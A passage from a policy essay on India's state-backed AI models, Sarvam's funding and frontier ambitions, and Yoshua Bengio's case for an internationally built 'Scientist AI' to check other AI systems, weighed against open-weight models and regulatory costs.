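Official policy is less devoted to small models than Bengio's criticism implies. The government told Parliament in July that the IndiaAI Mission supports 12 large language models and eight small ones. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the largest model from the start-up Sarvam has 105 billion parameters. The Mission had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips for 237 projects. That is enough to run about 1,060 chips non-stop for a year, which is very little for so many projects.

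Twelve organisations are developing the models. By November, Sarvam and BharatGen had each released several, and smaller developers had produced the video generator Varya and two models with only 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Several other developers, including Tech Mahindra, expect to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months. The government launched the newest, the Chariot-1 models, on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

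An official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not name a test. Such a figure can understate the gap. If the best model scores 95 per cent on a test and an Indian one scores 76, the Indian model has 80 per cent of the leader's score but fails almost five times as often. The government may nevertheless ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models. They would then be safe from another order like June's, but they might have to work with much weaker tools.

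Sarvam is making India's most serious attempt to build a frontier model. It plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and sell it at a fifth of its global rivals' prices, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. If it succeeds, replacing engineers will become slightly easier. In the example above, cutting the model's cost from $10 to $2 an attempt lowers the break-even success rate from 25 to 21 per cent.

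Sarvam has little money for such a project. It raised $345 million in 2026, most of what investors put into Indian-language AI that year (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). The government also planned to take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in return for subsidised computing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

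In November Sarvam announced that it would also run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers. Some critics thought this improper for a company with state support. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, put more of the blame on a government that picks champions without building an industry around them. The decision makes commercial sense because Sarvam can earn money from other developers' models while it learns to train its own.

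### The frontier and safety

Bengio urges another country, India, to pursue frontier AI. This may seem odd because he wants governments to restrain dangerous AI and has dismissed the case against regulation as "just propaganda".

He reconciles the two by asking for a different kind of frontier project, and has said he would support a "Manhattan Project" for safe AI that served the whole world. Developers would train his own design, Scientist AI, to work out what is true, without giving it goals of its own. He thinks they could build it mostly with existing techniques, at no greater cost, and use it to check what other AI systems do. Several countries working together could also stop one company or government from controlling the most powerful models.

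It is unclear whether such a system could compete with Claude, which companies pay for largely because it can work as an agent. A coalition could attach Scientist AI to an ordinary agent as a safeguard, but nobody has yet shown that this works with frontier models. A coalition that fell behind would also be tempted to shorten its safety tests, as a private company might be.

Using open-weight models is the cheapest way for India to secure its access, but it also conflicts most with Bengio's concern for safety. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the US government demanded it, but Moonshot can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

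"Just propaganda" is also too sweeping. Some AI companies have a financial interest in weak rules, but the Survey's economists, who don't sell AI models, raise a reasonable objection. Complying with regulation has a fixed cost, which is harder for small companies to bear. Spending $1 million is trivial for a company with revenue of $10 billion but takes a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The economists propose stricter duties for larger developers and riskier uses, which Bengio could presumably accept.

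The June order was meant to restrain a powerful model. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Indian users would need more than that, since an American law could still treat them differently from Americans. Bengio has called for international coordination on AI safety, and common rules could limit dangerous models without excluding people by nationality. Without such rules, each new American restriction gives India another reason to build a frontier model, whether or not it can make that model safe.
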